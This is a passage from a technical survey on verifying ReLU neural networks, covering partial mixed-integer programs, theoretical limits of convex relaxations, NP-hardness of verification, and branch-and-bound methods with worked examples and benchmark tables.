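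### Keeping a few indicators binary

Partial mixed-integer programming keeps some indicators binary and relaxes the rest. In the worst case, a program with K binary indicators requires solving 2^K linear programs, so it matters which indicators are kept binary.

Liao and colleagues choose which indicators to make binary by solving the relaxed program once and comparing each neuron's relaxed output with the output it should have. For a neuron that feeds directly into the objective, the score is this difference multiplied by the size of its weight. The score is never smaller than the improvement from making that neuron's indicator alone binary, so the method can safely skip a neuron with a score of zero.

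A neuron's positive score does not guarantee that making its variable binary will improve the bound. At the relaxed solution (1, 0) of the small network, both neurons score 0.5, but making only d₁ binary leaves the bound at −0.5. At (1, 1), the exact value of h₁ is 2 and the triangle still allows h₂ = 1, so their sum can reach 3. By symmetry, making only d₂ binary also leaves the bound at −0.5. Making both binary gives the true minimum of 0.5.

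The method computes l and u this way for each neuron, layer by layer. Zhao and colleagues shorten their programs by dropping distant layers, whereas this method keeps all earlier layers and relaxes most of their indicators. The following figures are for one image and the third layer of a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons.

| Binary indicators | Time | Average u − l |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
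| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42 s | 1.15 |
| 24 | 71 s | 1.08 |
| 29 | 373 s | 1.00 |
| 116 (all) | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

With 24 binary indicators, the method achieves 79% of the possible tightening in about 2% of the time the full program takes. Each indicator after that adds much more time.

Liao and colleagues combine the two approaches in a verifier called Hybrid MILP. It runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and then uses partial programs on the images that remain undecided. They tested it on 100 images per network, choosing mostly networks that are hard to verify.

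| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit: undecided | Average time | Hybrid MILP: undecided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 50% | 1,026 s | 13% | 46 s |
| Digits, 6 layers of 500 | 50% | 1,002 s | 10% | 402 s |
| CNN-B-Adv | 20% | 373 s | 11% | 417 s |

On the first network, raising α,β-CROWN's time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds reduced the undecided share only from 57% to 50%. An older variant that computes early bounds with full mixed-integer programs also left 13% undecided there, in 92 seconds, but it could not run on the two larger networks. On an easily verified network with over 100,000 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN alone decided every image in about two seconds, so the partial programs were not needed.

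### Choosing a method

The fastest bound and an attack should come first, since many problems need nothing more. If the bound is still negative, its distance from zero can suggest what is wrong, provided we compare it with margins on the same network. A bound in the negative hundreds, when the smallest margin found by attack is around 1, usually means that errors in l and u have built up through the layers. A single cut near the output is unlikely to recover that much, so it is better to tighten the pre-activation bounds. A few cuts, or work on a small group of neurons, are more likely to help when the bound is just below zero. If the attack's margin is also close to zero, only a nearly exact method can prove the property.

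The time per bound matters more if branching is likely to follow. A method that doubles the time for every case must more than halve the number of cases to save time. Cuts and tighter values of l and u found at the root remain valid in every case, so the verifier needs to compute them only once, although each cut adds some work to later bounds. The verifier has to solve a semidefinite program again for each case, so this method is better suited to problems where one solve is likely to be enough.

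With partial mixed-integer programming, the solver's progress helps determine how many binary indicators to use. For the output of CNN-B-Adv, Liao and colleagues start with at least 45 and add more, up to 300, until the solver's best solution has a margin of about 0.1. They then wait for the solver to prove a lower bound above zero. If the best solution has a negative margin, the solver cannot prove such a bound on the same program, however long it runs.

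## What no relaxation of bounded scope can prove

Most relaxations limit how many neurons or layers a single constraint can connect. The triangle relaxation connects one pre-activation to one output, and PRIMA's inequalities cover a small group of neurons in the same layer. For each such limit, there are networks on which the relaxation gives a bound below the true minimum, even when the verifier solves it exactly. NP-hardness separately restricts how quickly any method can find the sign of the true minimum, whatever constraints it uses.

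### Interval bounds and the absolute value

A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, each ReLU outputs at most 0.5, so interval arithmetic bounds their sum by 1, although |x| never exceeds 0.5. For the margin 0.8 − |x|, the true minimum is 0.3 and the interval lower bound is −0.2.

A different network for |x| might have exact interval bounds on this box, but none has them on every box. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves a more general statement by induction on the network's operations. If a ReLU network gives the same output v at several inputs, then for some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs, the computed interval still contains v. Since |x| = 1 at both −1 and 1, the interval computed for any ReLU network for |x| contains 1 on some box strictly inside [−1, 1], even though every true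 output there is below 1.

Interval bounds can still be as close to exact as we like if we are free to choose the network. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier theorem that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any ε > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function so that its interval bounds are within ε of the function's true range on every box. But that network may be very different from the one a verifier has to check, and a proof about one network does not carry over to another unless we also know how far apart their outputs can be.

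### The triangle and the maximum of two inputs

The triangle relaxation is exact for |x| on the box above. The upper sides for the two ReLUs, (x + 0.5)/2 and (−x + 0.5)/2, add up to 0.5, which is the maximum of |x| on that box. Baader and colleagues show that every convex piecewise linear function of one input can be represented by a network whose triangle bounds are exact on every interval.

With two inputs this fails for a very simple function:

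max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let both inputs range from 0 to 1. The pre-activation x₁ − x₂ then lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation allows ReLU outputs up to (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 on max(x₁, x₂). At (1, 1) this bound is 1.5, but the true value is 1. For the margin c − max(x₁, x₂), the property holds for every c above 1, but the triangle relaxation proves it only for c above 1.5.

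Rewriting the network cannot remove this error everywhere. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂), however deep or wide, has exact triangle bounds on every box. A finite network has finitely many linear regions, so there is a small square centred on the line x₁ = x₂ in which every neuron is either stable or switches exactly on that line. Within that square, they can collapse the network into a linear term plus a multiple of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) without loosening the triangle bound. The only function of that form equal to the maximum is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and on a square of side s its triangle upper bound is too high by s/2.

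This theorem does not contradict the approximation theorem, because the square may be tiny, and the error is then tiny too. It applies to every method that relaxes each ReLU using only its own pre-activation and output, including the duals whose best value equals that of the root relaxation. It does not apply to Anderson and colleagues' formulation, which uses a neuron's inputs separately. On the unit square, that formulation adds the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives the exact upper bound of 1.

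### Relaxing a whole layer at once

Relaxing more neurons jointly removes some of these errors. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, study the tightest relaxation that works one layer at a time. For each layer, it takes the set of inputs that the earlier constraints allow, forms the convex hull of all input-output pairs the layer can produce on that set, and passes the resulting outputs to the next layer. No constraint connects non-adjacent layers.

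For a network with one hidden layer, this relaxation is exact. The margin is a linear function of the hidden outputs, so the convex hull leaves its minimum unchanged, and the bound on the small network is 0.5. A second hidden layer can make it fail, as the researchers show with two inputs in [−1, 1]:

z₁ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5

z₂ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

u₁ = ReLU(z₁), u₂ = ReLU(z₂)

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

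Each absolute value takes two ReLUs in the second hidden layer.

If both first-layer neurons are active, u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so f ≥ 2 − (u₁ + u₂) ≥ 1. If either neuron is inactive, its output is 0 and its term in f equals 1. The true minimum is therefore 1, which the network reaches at u = (1, 0), for example.

The input (−1, −1) produces u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) produces u = (0, 2). The convex hull of the first layer's outputs therefore contains the midpoint of these two points, (1, 1). No input produces (1, 1), but the second layer's constraints cannot exclude it because they only describe how that layer transforms the values it receives. The margin at (1, 1) would be 0, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. The bound is exactly 0 because f is a sum of ReLU outputs, which the relaxation keeps nonnegative. If we subtract 0.5 from f, the true minimum becomes 0.5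 and the bound becomes −0.5, as with the triangle on the small network.

The same argument works wherever we cut a network into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂:

layerwise lower bound ≤ smallest value of f₂ over the convex hull of f₁'s outputs

The bound misses the true minimum whenever f₂ has a lower value at some unreachable point of that hull than at any reachable one.

### Errors of any size, across any fixed number of layers

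Mao and colleagues use this inequality to prove that the error has no upper limit. They show that for any convex polytope of inputs with more than one point and any T > 0, some ReLU network has a layerwise lower bound at least T below its true minimum.

The proof first maps the inputs linearly onto a single number t between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes u₁ = ReLU(t + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(t). As t increases, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns and moves to (2, 1). The midpoint of the two ends, (1, 0.5), is in the convex hull but not on the path. The margin is

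2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 0.5|

which is 0 at that midpoint and at least T everywhere on the path.

Larger output weights alone can make T large, so a large T means little by itself. The paper therefore also proves that the computed range of outputs can be any number of times wider than the true range.

Constraints that span several layers do not solve the problem in general, even when the relaxation forms the exact convex hull over every run of r consecutive layers. Mao and colleagues insert identity layers between f₁ and f₂ until no run of r layers includes layers from both. The network still computes the same function, but the relaxation again passes the convex hull of f₁'s outputs to f₂.

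This works even if r grows with the network's depth, as long as it stays below a fixed fraction of the total. The example above has five layers when weighted sums and ReLUs count separately. To make a relaxation that spans half of all layers fail, the construction adds seven dummy layers, so the network has 12 layers and the relaxation covers six at a time. Only a relaxation that spans all 12 is certain to be exact, and computing it amounts to solving the original problem. The cuts in GCP-CROWN can involve any layers, so this theorem does not limit them, although a verifier may not find the cuts it needs.

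Similar theorems hold for sigmoid and tanh networks. The researchers have also formalised their results in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

### Rewriting the network or dividing the inputs

Mao and colleagues give two ways to make the layerwise relaxation exact again. The first adds neurons to the end of the network. If the true outputs run from m to n, replace the output y with

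m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n)

This leaves every value between m and n unchanged and clips anything outside that range. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m. That is a linear inequality on two neurons in the same layer, so the layerwise relaxation preserves it, and the computed bounds are exactly m and n.

According to the paper, the method is impractical because it needs the exact bounds in advance. It is also circular for verification. Clipping the small network at m = 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.5, but the clipped network matches the original only if the original margin never falls below 0.5, which is a stronger claim than the one being verified.

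The paper says that single-neuron relaxations cannot be made exact by rewriting the network, because of the theorem about the maximum. But Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box, whereas the clipping theorem fixes one input set. For one fixed set, even interval arithmetic is exact after two clips in sequence. Let v = ReLU(y − m), which is never negative, and output n − ReLU(n − m − v). The last ReLU lies between 0 and n − m, so the interval for the output is exactly m to n.

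The second way is to divide the input set into convex pieces. If each piece remains a convex polytope after every layer, the hulls add no unreachable points, and the layerwise relaxation is exact on each piece. Fewer pieces are often enough to determine the sign of the minimum margin. In the two-layer example, we can split the box by the sign of z₁. Where z₁ ≤ 0, u₁ is 0 and the bound is 1. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the hull is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0), and the lowest margin on it is 0.5, at (1, 0.5). Both bounds are positive, so one split proves the property.

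The layerwise relaxation can need far fewer pieces than a single-neuron one. Mao and colleagues compare them on a network that computes the maximum of d inputs, two values at a time. The layerwise relaxation is exact without any splits, whereas a single-neuron method that splits until every neuron is stable produces 2^(d−1) pieces. But this count is for exact bounds, and proving a property only requires a bound with the right sign. With three inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.9 on the maximum, so it proves that 2 − max(x₁, x₂, x₃) is positive without any splits.

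### What the theorems leave open for trained networks

These theorems start with a fixed relaxation and construct a network on which it is inexact. For any given network, a relaxation with a wide enough span is exact, so no single network makes every relaxation inexact.

The constructed networks are also unusual in that the second part has its lowest margin at a point the first part never produces. Ordinary training is not designed to produce this feature, but does nothing to prevent it. The theorems therefore do not establish how often a trained network has an error larger than its true minimum. Experiments are needed to measure that. In those of Salman and colleagues, the size of the error depended heavily on how the network had been trained.

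The theorems also do not rule out accurate networks that are easy to verify. If a continuous classifier has margins above some fixed positive number on all the boxes of interest, the approximation theorem guarantees that some ReLU network has nearly the same scores and that interval arithmetic can certify it. The theorem does not provide a training method for finding such a network or guarantee that its size is practical. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations but leave the algorithms to future work.

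### NP-hardness

The theorems about layers hold even for a verifier with unlimited time, whereas NP-hardness concerns running time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Deciding whether a network has a counterexample in a given box is such a problem, because the counterexample is the proof. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the problem is in NP for all piecewise linear activation functions. It is also NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such algorithms exist is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

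Katz and colleagues proved that verifying deep networks is NP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extended this result to networks with one hidden layer and one output. The layerwise relaxation is exact for those networks, so computing its bound must also be NP-hard.

A construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, makes the connection to logic easy to follow. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause contains three literals, which are variables or their negations, and needs at least one of them to be true. Every variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and negation turns x into 1 − x. A clause whose literals have values a, b and c contributes

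(2/3)·[ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3)

If k ≥ 1 of the literals are 1 and the others are 0, the first part is k/3 and the second is (k − 1)/3, so the clause contributes 1/3. If all three are 0, it contributes nothing. Soltanalian proves that fractional inputs never help, because rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the total.

For a formula with m clauses, the margin is m/3 minus the total. Its true minimum is s/3, where s is the smallest number of clauses an assignment can leave false. The margin is therefore positive throughout the box exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast verifier that always decided correctly whether the margin is positive throughout the box would be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

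The root relaxation of these networks gives a bound of exactly 0 for every formula, satisfiable or not. The upper side of the triangle for ReLU(a − 1/2) is a/2, so the relaxed contribution of a clause is at most the smaller of (a + b + c)/3 and 1/3. Setting every input to 1/2 reaches 1/3 for all clauses at once, which makes the bound 0. For example, if a formula contains all eight possible clauses on three variables, every assignment makes exactly one clause false. Its network has 32 ReLUs and a true minimum of 1/3, but the root bound is still 0.

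Unless P = NP, every lower bound computable in polynomial time has the wrong sign on some network whose property is true. This applies to semidefinite relaxations and all other polynomial-time bounds, including those not yet invented. It does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify, because hardness describes how worst-case running time grows with network size.

To test whether the hard cases depend on finely tuned weights, Soltanalian adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight and bias. The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is also NP-hard, and the noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). So no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial expected time on the noisy version of every network, unless fast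 randomised algorithms exist for all of NP. Soltanalian adds that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Restricting the number of inputs helps, but it does not always make verification tractable. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons, a verifier can enumerate all the linear regions in roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, which is polynomial in n if d and ℓ are fixed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that d probably cannot be removed from the exponent, even for one hidden layer. If depth can grow, verification is NP-hard even with a single input.

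### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness alone does not establish that verification takes exponential time. To argue that it does, researchers have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an AI-generated algorithm and a proof checked in Lean. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Fortnow, gives its running time as a polynomial factor times 2 to a power of order

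n · log log n / √(log n)

which grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model found.

Froese and colleagues conclude that enumerating linear regions is essentially optimal, but only under ETH, so that conclusion no longer has a proof. It could still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, refuting a hypothesis does not refute its consequences. Their NP-hardness results do not use ETH, and their results on removing d from the exponent rest on a different standard assumption.

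The refutation does not make verifiers faster. The new algorithm solves SAT problems with a fixed number of literals per clause. Fortnow explains that it gives nothing new for NP problems such as travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables, and a verification problem would also need translating. Even for SAT, the algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the standard method in today's SAT solvers.

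Some exponential lower bounds need no unproved assumption because they apply to one method rather than to all algorithms. In a classic example from Robert Jeroslow in 1974, n binary variables must sum to n/2, where n is odd. This has no solution, because whole numbers cannot sum to a fraction. Consider a solver that fixes variables one at a time and checks only the linear relaxation. Whichever (n − 1)/2 variables it fixes, and whatever values it gives them, the others can still take fractional values that bring the sum to n/2. The solver therefore cannot discard any case before that depth, and it faces at least 2^((n−1)/2) cases. For n = 101 that is 2^50, about a quadrillion, although a solver that used the parity argument would finish immediately.

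## Branching until every case is proved or a counterexample appears

When a relaxation leaves a property undecided, a verifier can divide the inputs into cases and bound each case separately. It usually divides on an unstable neuron, putting the inputs that make the neuron inactive in one case and those that make it active in the other. Within each case the neuron is linear, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation and the bound usually rises. Branch and bound, a method from integer programming, repeats this step on every case that remains undecided. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* showed that earlier complete verifiers such as Reluplex and Planet are special cases of it.

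### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of undecided cases. At first the list contains only the original problem, with its negative root bound.

1. Pick a case and remove it from the list.
2. Choose a neuron that is still unstable in that case.
3. Create two new cases, one with the added constraint z ≤ 0 (inactive) and one with z ≥ 0 (active).
4. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each new case.
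5. Discard any new case whose bound is above zero.
6. For each case that remains, run the network on the input that the bound calculation produced. If the margin there is zero or less, stop, because the property is false.
7. Add the remaining cases to the list. If the list is empty, stop, because the property is true. Otherwise return to step 1.

A GPU can work on many cases at once. De Palma and colleagues bounded 200 or 300 at a time in their experiments with the tighter single-neuron relaxation.

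Every input satisfies z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0, so the cases always cover the whole box. Inputs with z = 0 belong to both cases, but this overlap doesn't change the minimum. The true minimum over the box is therefore the smallest of the cases' minima, and the smallest of their lower bounds is a valid lower bound for the whole box. That lower bound takes both closed and open cases into account, although only open cases can make it negative.

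A verifier can stop branching at any time and still report a valid bound. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied branch and bound to an adversarially trained digit classifier. CROWN without branching verified 1% of the images, and branching raised this to 70.5%, with an average time of 21 seconds. Attacks succeeded on enough images that no verifier could exceed 76.5%.

### Why the search ends

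Each split fixes one neuron, so if k neurons are unstable at the root, the tree is at most k splits deep and has at most 2^k leaves. At a leaf where every neuron is fixed, no triangle relaxations remain, so the linear program describes the network exactly on that part of the box.

The verifier can discard the leaf if that program has no solution, because then no input produces this pattern of active and inactive neurons. It can also discard the leaf if the minimum is above zero. If the minimum is zero or less, the solution is a real run of the network, and its input is a counterexample.

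An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs could produce as many as 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Branch and bound is practical only when it proves most cases long before it has fixed every neuron as active or inactive.

### The tree for the small network

The small network, with margin f = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, has a root bound of −0.5. Suppose the verifier splits neuron 1 first.

If neuron 1 is inactive, h₁ = 0. Since h₂ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5, which proves this case.

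If neuron 1 is active, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but neuron 2 still has its triangle. The sum of the outputs satisfies

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3

so the bound is still −0.5. The relaxed program reaches it at (1, 1), where it allows h₂ = 1 and the real value is 0. Running the network on (1, 1) gives a margin of 0.5, so this input is not a counterexample, and the verifier splits neuron 2.

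| Case | Lower bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Root | −0.5 | split neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | 0.5 | closed |
| Neuron 1 active | −0.5 | split neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 0.5 | closed |
| Both active | 0.5 | closed |

The proof has three leaves, one fewer than the four activity patterns, because the case with neuron 1 inactive needed no split on neuron 2. The overall bound stayed at −0.5 after the first split and rose to 0.5 after the second.

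### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the range of an input in half. When x₁ is between −1 and 0, both pre-activations lie between −2 and 1, and the upper side of each triangle is h ≤ (z + 2)/3. Then h₁ + h₂ is at most (2x₁ + 4)/3, which is at most 4/3, so the lower bound is about 1.17 and the property is proved on this half.

For x₁ between 0 and 1, the pre-activations lie between −1 and 2, and the upper sides are h ≤ 2(z + 1)/3. The sum is at most 8/3, and the bound is about −0.17. Splitting this box at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, so three boxes also prove the property. Starting with x₂ would have been worse, because both halves would then have a bound of −0.17.

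Halving an input's range can narrow the ranges of neurons in every layer, whereas splitting a neuron makes only that neuron linear. Input splitting is therefore attractive when a network has few inputs, such as the five in ACAS Xu. It works badly on images. For example, if a first-layer neuron gives equal weight to all 3,072 coordinates of a small colour image, halving one coordinate's range narrows the neuron's pre-activation range by only 1 part in 6,144. De Palma and colleagues, in their work on Lagrangian decomposition, cite earlier experiments in which splitting neurons was already preferable for convolutional networks with about a thousand neurons.

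Unlike the other kind of search, input splitting has no final level at which the relaxation must be exact, because a box can always be halved again. But the relaxation gap shrinks with the box, so the search still ends unless the true minimum is exactly zero.

Some input sets need a different kind of branching. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies classifiers against an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount. With five pixels out of 784, there are about 2.4 × 10^12 possible sets of pixels. The verifier branches on which pixels change. If the bound is still not positive once all the pixels are fixed, it passes the case to a mixed-integer solver. For five pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier tool.

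### A split as a multiplier

A linear-programming solver handles a split easily by adding one constraint, such as z ≥ 0. Plain CROWN treats the split neuron as linear but still minimises over the whole input box, including inputs that violate this constraint. β-CROWN (Wang et al.) uses a multiplier to account for the constraint.

The original small network does not need the correction, because in each of its cases the minimum over the box is already at an input that satisfies the splits. Changing the sign of h₁ shows the problem:

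f = 2.5 + h₁ − h₂

The true minimum is 0.5, and CROWN proves it at the root if the lower line for neuron 1 has slope 0. Now split neuron 1 anyway. In the active case h₁ = x₁ + x₂, and CROWN's bound becomes

f ≥ 2.5 + (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = 1.5 + 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂

Its minimum over the box is −0.5, at (−1, −1). Neuron 1 is inactive at that input, which is therefore outside the case, and the split has made the bound worse.

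β-CROWN adds the term −β(x₁ + x₂), with β ≥ 0. The term is zero or negative throughout the active case, so the result is still a lower bound there:

1.5 + (0.5 − β)x₁ + (1.5 − β)x₂

Its minimum over the box is 1.5 − |0.5 − β| − |1.5 − β|. This is −0.5 at β = 0, 0 at β = 0.25, and 0.5 for every β from 0.5 to 1.5.

In a deep network, the backward pass does the same at every layer. At each neuron the search has split, it subtracts β from the coefficient if the neuron is active and adds β if it is inactive. For fixed multipliers β, this takes about as much computation as CROWN. Gradient ascent then adjusts β and the slopes α together. With l and u fixed, the best values give the same bound as the linear program with the split constraints.

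The gain in speed is large. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on the early competition benchmark, which uses three CIFAR-10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep. All the properties to be verified are true. The figures below are averages for Base, which has 3,172 ReLUs, with a limit of one hour per property. FSB and BaBSR are rules for choosing which neurons to branch on.

| Bounding method | Branches | Time | Timed out |
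|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming solver, BaBSR | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 36% |
| CROWN on a GPU, no split constraints | 119,523 | 695 s | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 s | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 208,018 | 118 s | 3% |

The linear-programming verifier took about 2.3 seconds per branch, while β-CROWN with the same rule took about 0.4 milliseconds. The first two rows come from earlier papers, so some of the difference may be due to hardware.

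### The exact check at the leaves

Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, but completeness also depends on how well β is optimized. At a leaf with every neuron fixed, the best multipliers give the exact minimum, and Wang and colleagues use this to prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete. In practice the ascent takes a limited number of steps, so it may stop at a negative bound on a leaf whose true minimum is positive, with no neuron left to split. The verifier then has to continue the ascent until the sign is clear or pass the leaf to a linear-programming solver, which also returns a counterexample if the leaf contains one.

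The multipliers can also expose cases that contain no inputs. Suppose the small network had a third neuron with pre-activation x₁ + 0.5, and consider the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are active and the third is inactive. The first two conditions imply x₁ ≥ 0 and the last implies x₁ ≤ −0.5, so the case is empty. With multipliers β, β and 2β, the added terms are

−β(x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ − x₂) + 2β(x₁ + 0.5) = β

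When a case is empty, raising the multipliers β raises the bound without limit, and the verifier counts the case as proved once the bound passes zero. CROWN without these multipliers can leave an empty case with a negative bound even at a leaf, so a complete verifier built on it needs a linear-programming solver.

### Choosing which neuron to split

BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would change the bound, then splits the neuron with the highest estimate. It uses the fast propagation method of Wong and Kolter, so it doesn't have to bound any new cases before choosing. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these estimates only to select a few candidates. It then computes the bounds that would result from splitting each candidate and picks the one with the largest improvement. In the table above, FSB takes more work per choice but reduces the number of branches by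 more than half.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, look at the input where the proof failed. When CROWN's bound is negative, the corner of the box that minimises its linear function is a suspected counterexample. If the real margin there is positive, some triangle must be too loose at that input. Their rule, DRG-BaB, gives each neuron the score

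size of its coefficient × (upper line − real output at that input)

and splits the neuron with the highest score.

A neuron with a wide range can have a small error at the relevant input. In an example from the paper, neuron A has a range from −2 to 18, neuron B has a range from −4 to 4, and their weights are equal. At the suspected counterexample, A's pre-activation is 8 and its upper line is too high by 1. B's pre-activation is 0 and its upper line is too high by 2, so B is the better choice for branching even though its range is less than half as wide.

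The score is zero for neurons with a positive coefficient. Those neurons use the lower line, and α-CROWN can adjust its slope, but only a narrower range or a split can lower the upper line. Leaving out the lower-line errors cut the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on the Base problems that both versions solved.

The comparison with other rules is less one-sided. Each entry gives the mean number of branches and the mean time.

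| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

On average, FSB needed the fewest branches on every network and was fastest on all but Deep. A few hard problems dominate these averages. On Wide, DRG-BaB was slightly better than BaBSR on a typical problem, with a median of 4 branches compared with 5, but much worse on the hardest ones.

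### Looking more than one split ahead

FSB evaluates only one split ahead, which can be misleading. In the small network, splitting either neuron gives bounds of 0.5 and −0.5, so neither choice improves the worse case. Only simulating two successive splits shows that both choices lead to a proof.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate two splits for each candidate. They do this only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice affects the most cases, and then return to a cheaper rule. Their scores favour balanced splits. In the verifier Marabou, if a split stabilises a neurons in one case and b in the other, the score is

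ab/(a + b + 1)

A split that stabilises nine neurons on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8, while one that stabilises five on each side scores about 2.3.

The effect of lookahead in Marabou depended on the benchmark. On 235 problems whose input regions are defined by patterns of neuron activity, lookahead with BaBSR solved 47, compared with 30 for BaBSR alone. With other settings for depth and number of candidates, it solved between 36 and 47. On most of the digit classifiers, the difference was a few problems out of 500, and lookahead sometimes solved fewer. Lookahead can also slow down easy problems. It increased the time for one from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, while reducing the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

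Adding lookahead to α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, solved two more problems across six networks. On problems that needed branching, the average speedup ranged from 15% to 24%.

The simulations can also stabilise other neurons. If a neuron's lower bound is above zero in both simulated cases, the neuron is active for every input in the current case, whichever neuron the verifier then splits. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but call it unsound for α,β-CROWN, because tightening l and u can change CROWN's choice of slopes and make later bounds looser. That can weaken a bound, but the worse of two valid bounds is still valid, so it should not produce a false proof.

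### Skipping cases along a path

Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound after every split. If a path through the tree needs six splits before its bound becomes positive, the bounds computed after the first five do not close it. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to jump directly to the depth at which a path closes.

Their better method extrapolates from earlier bounds. If the root bound is −6 and the bound after two splits is −4, the average gain is 1 per split, so the path should close at depth 6. The verifier fixes the states of all six neurons and computes the bound for that case. It then searches backwards or forwards for the shallowest case on the path that closes. The jump reduces the number of bounds to compute without leaving out any inputs, because the verifier must still prove six sibling cases, one for each neuron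 with its state reversed.

The method works best when bounds rise steadily along a path. With fixed l and u and an exactly solved linear program, a child's bound is never below its parent's, because the child has an extra constraint. α,β-CROWN stops its ascent early, so a child's bound can fall below its parent's, but it rarely does. In the trees that Ren and colleagues recorded, between 0.1% and 3.4% of splits lowered the bound, depending on the network.

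On 500 problems, extrapolation cut α,β-CROWN's average time by 17% to 29% on the five networks. The largest reduction was 44.7%, and in the worst case the method was 16.7% slower because it overshot and had to search back. The experiments ran on a machine with eight CPU cores, and skipping a case may save less time on a GPU that bounds hundreds of cases together.

### Using a closed case in the rest of the tree

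In the basic algorithm, closing one case has no effect on the others. BICCOS, developed by Zhou and colleagues, turns each closed case into a cut that the verifier can use throughout the tree.

Suppose the verifier has closed the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so the verifier can add

d₁ + d₃ ≥ 1

In general, if a closed case fixes p neurons as active and others as inactive, the cut is

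(sum of d over the active ones) − (sum of d over the inactive ones) ≤ p − 1

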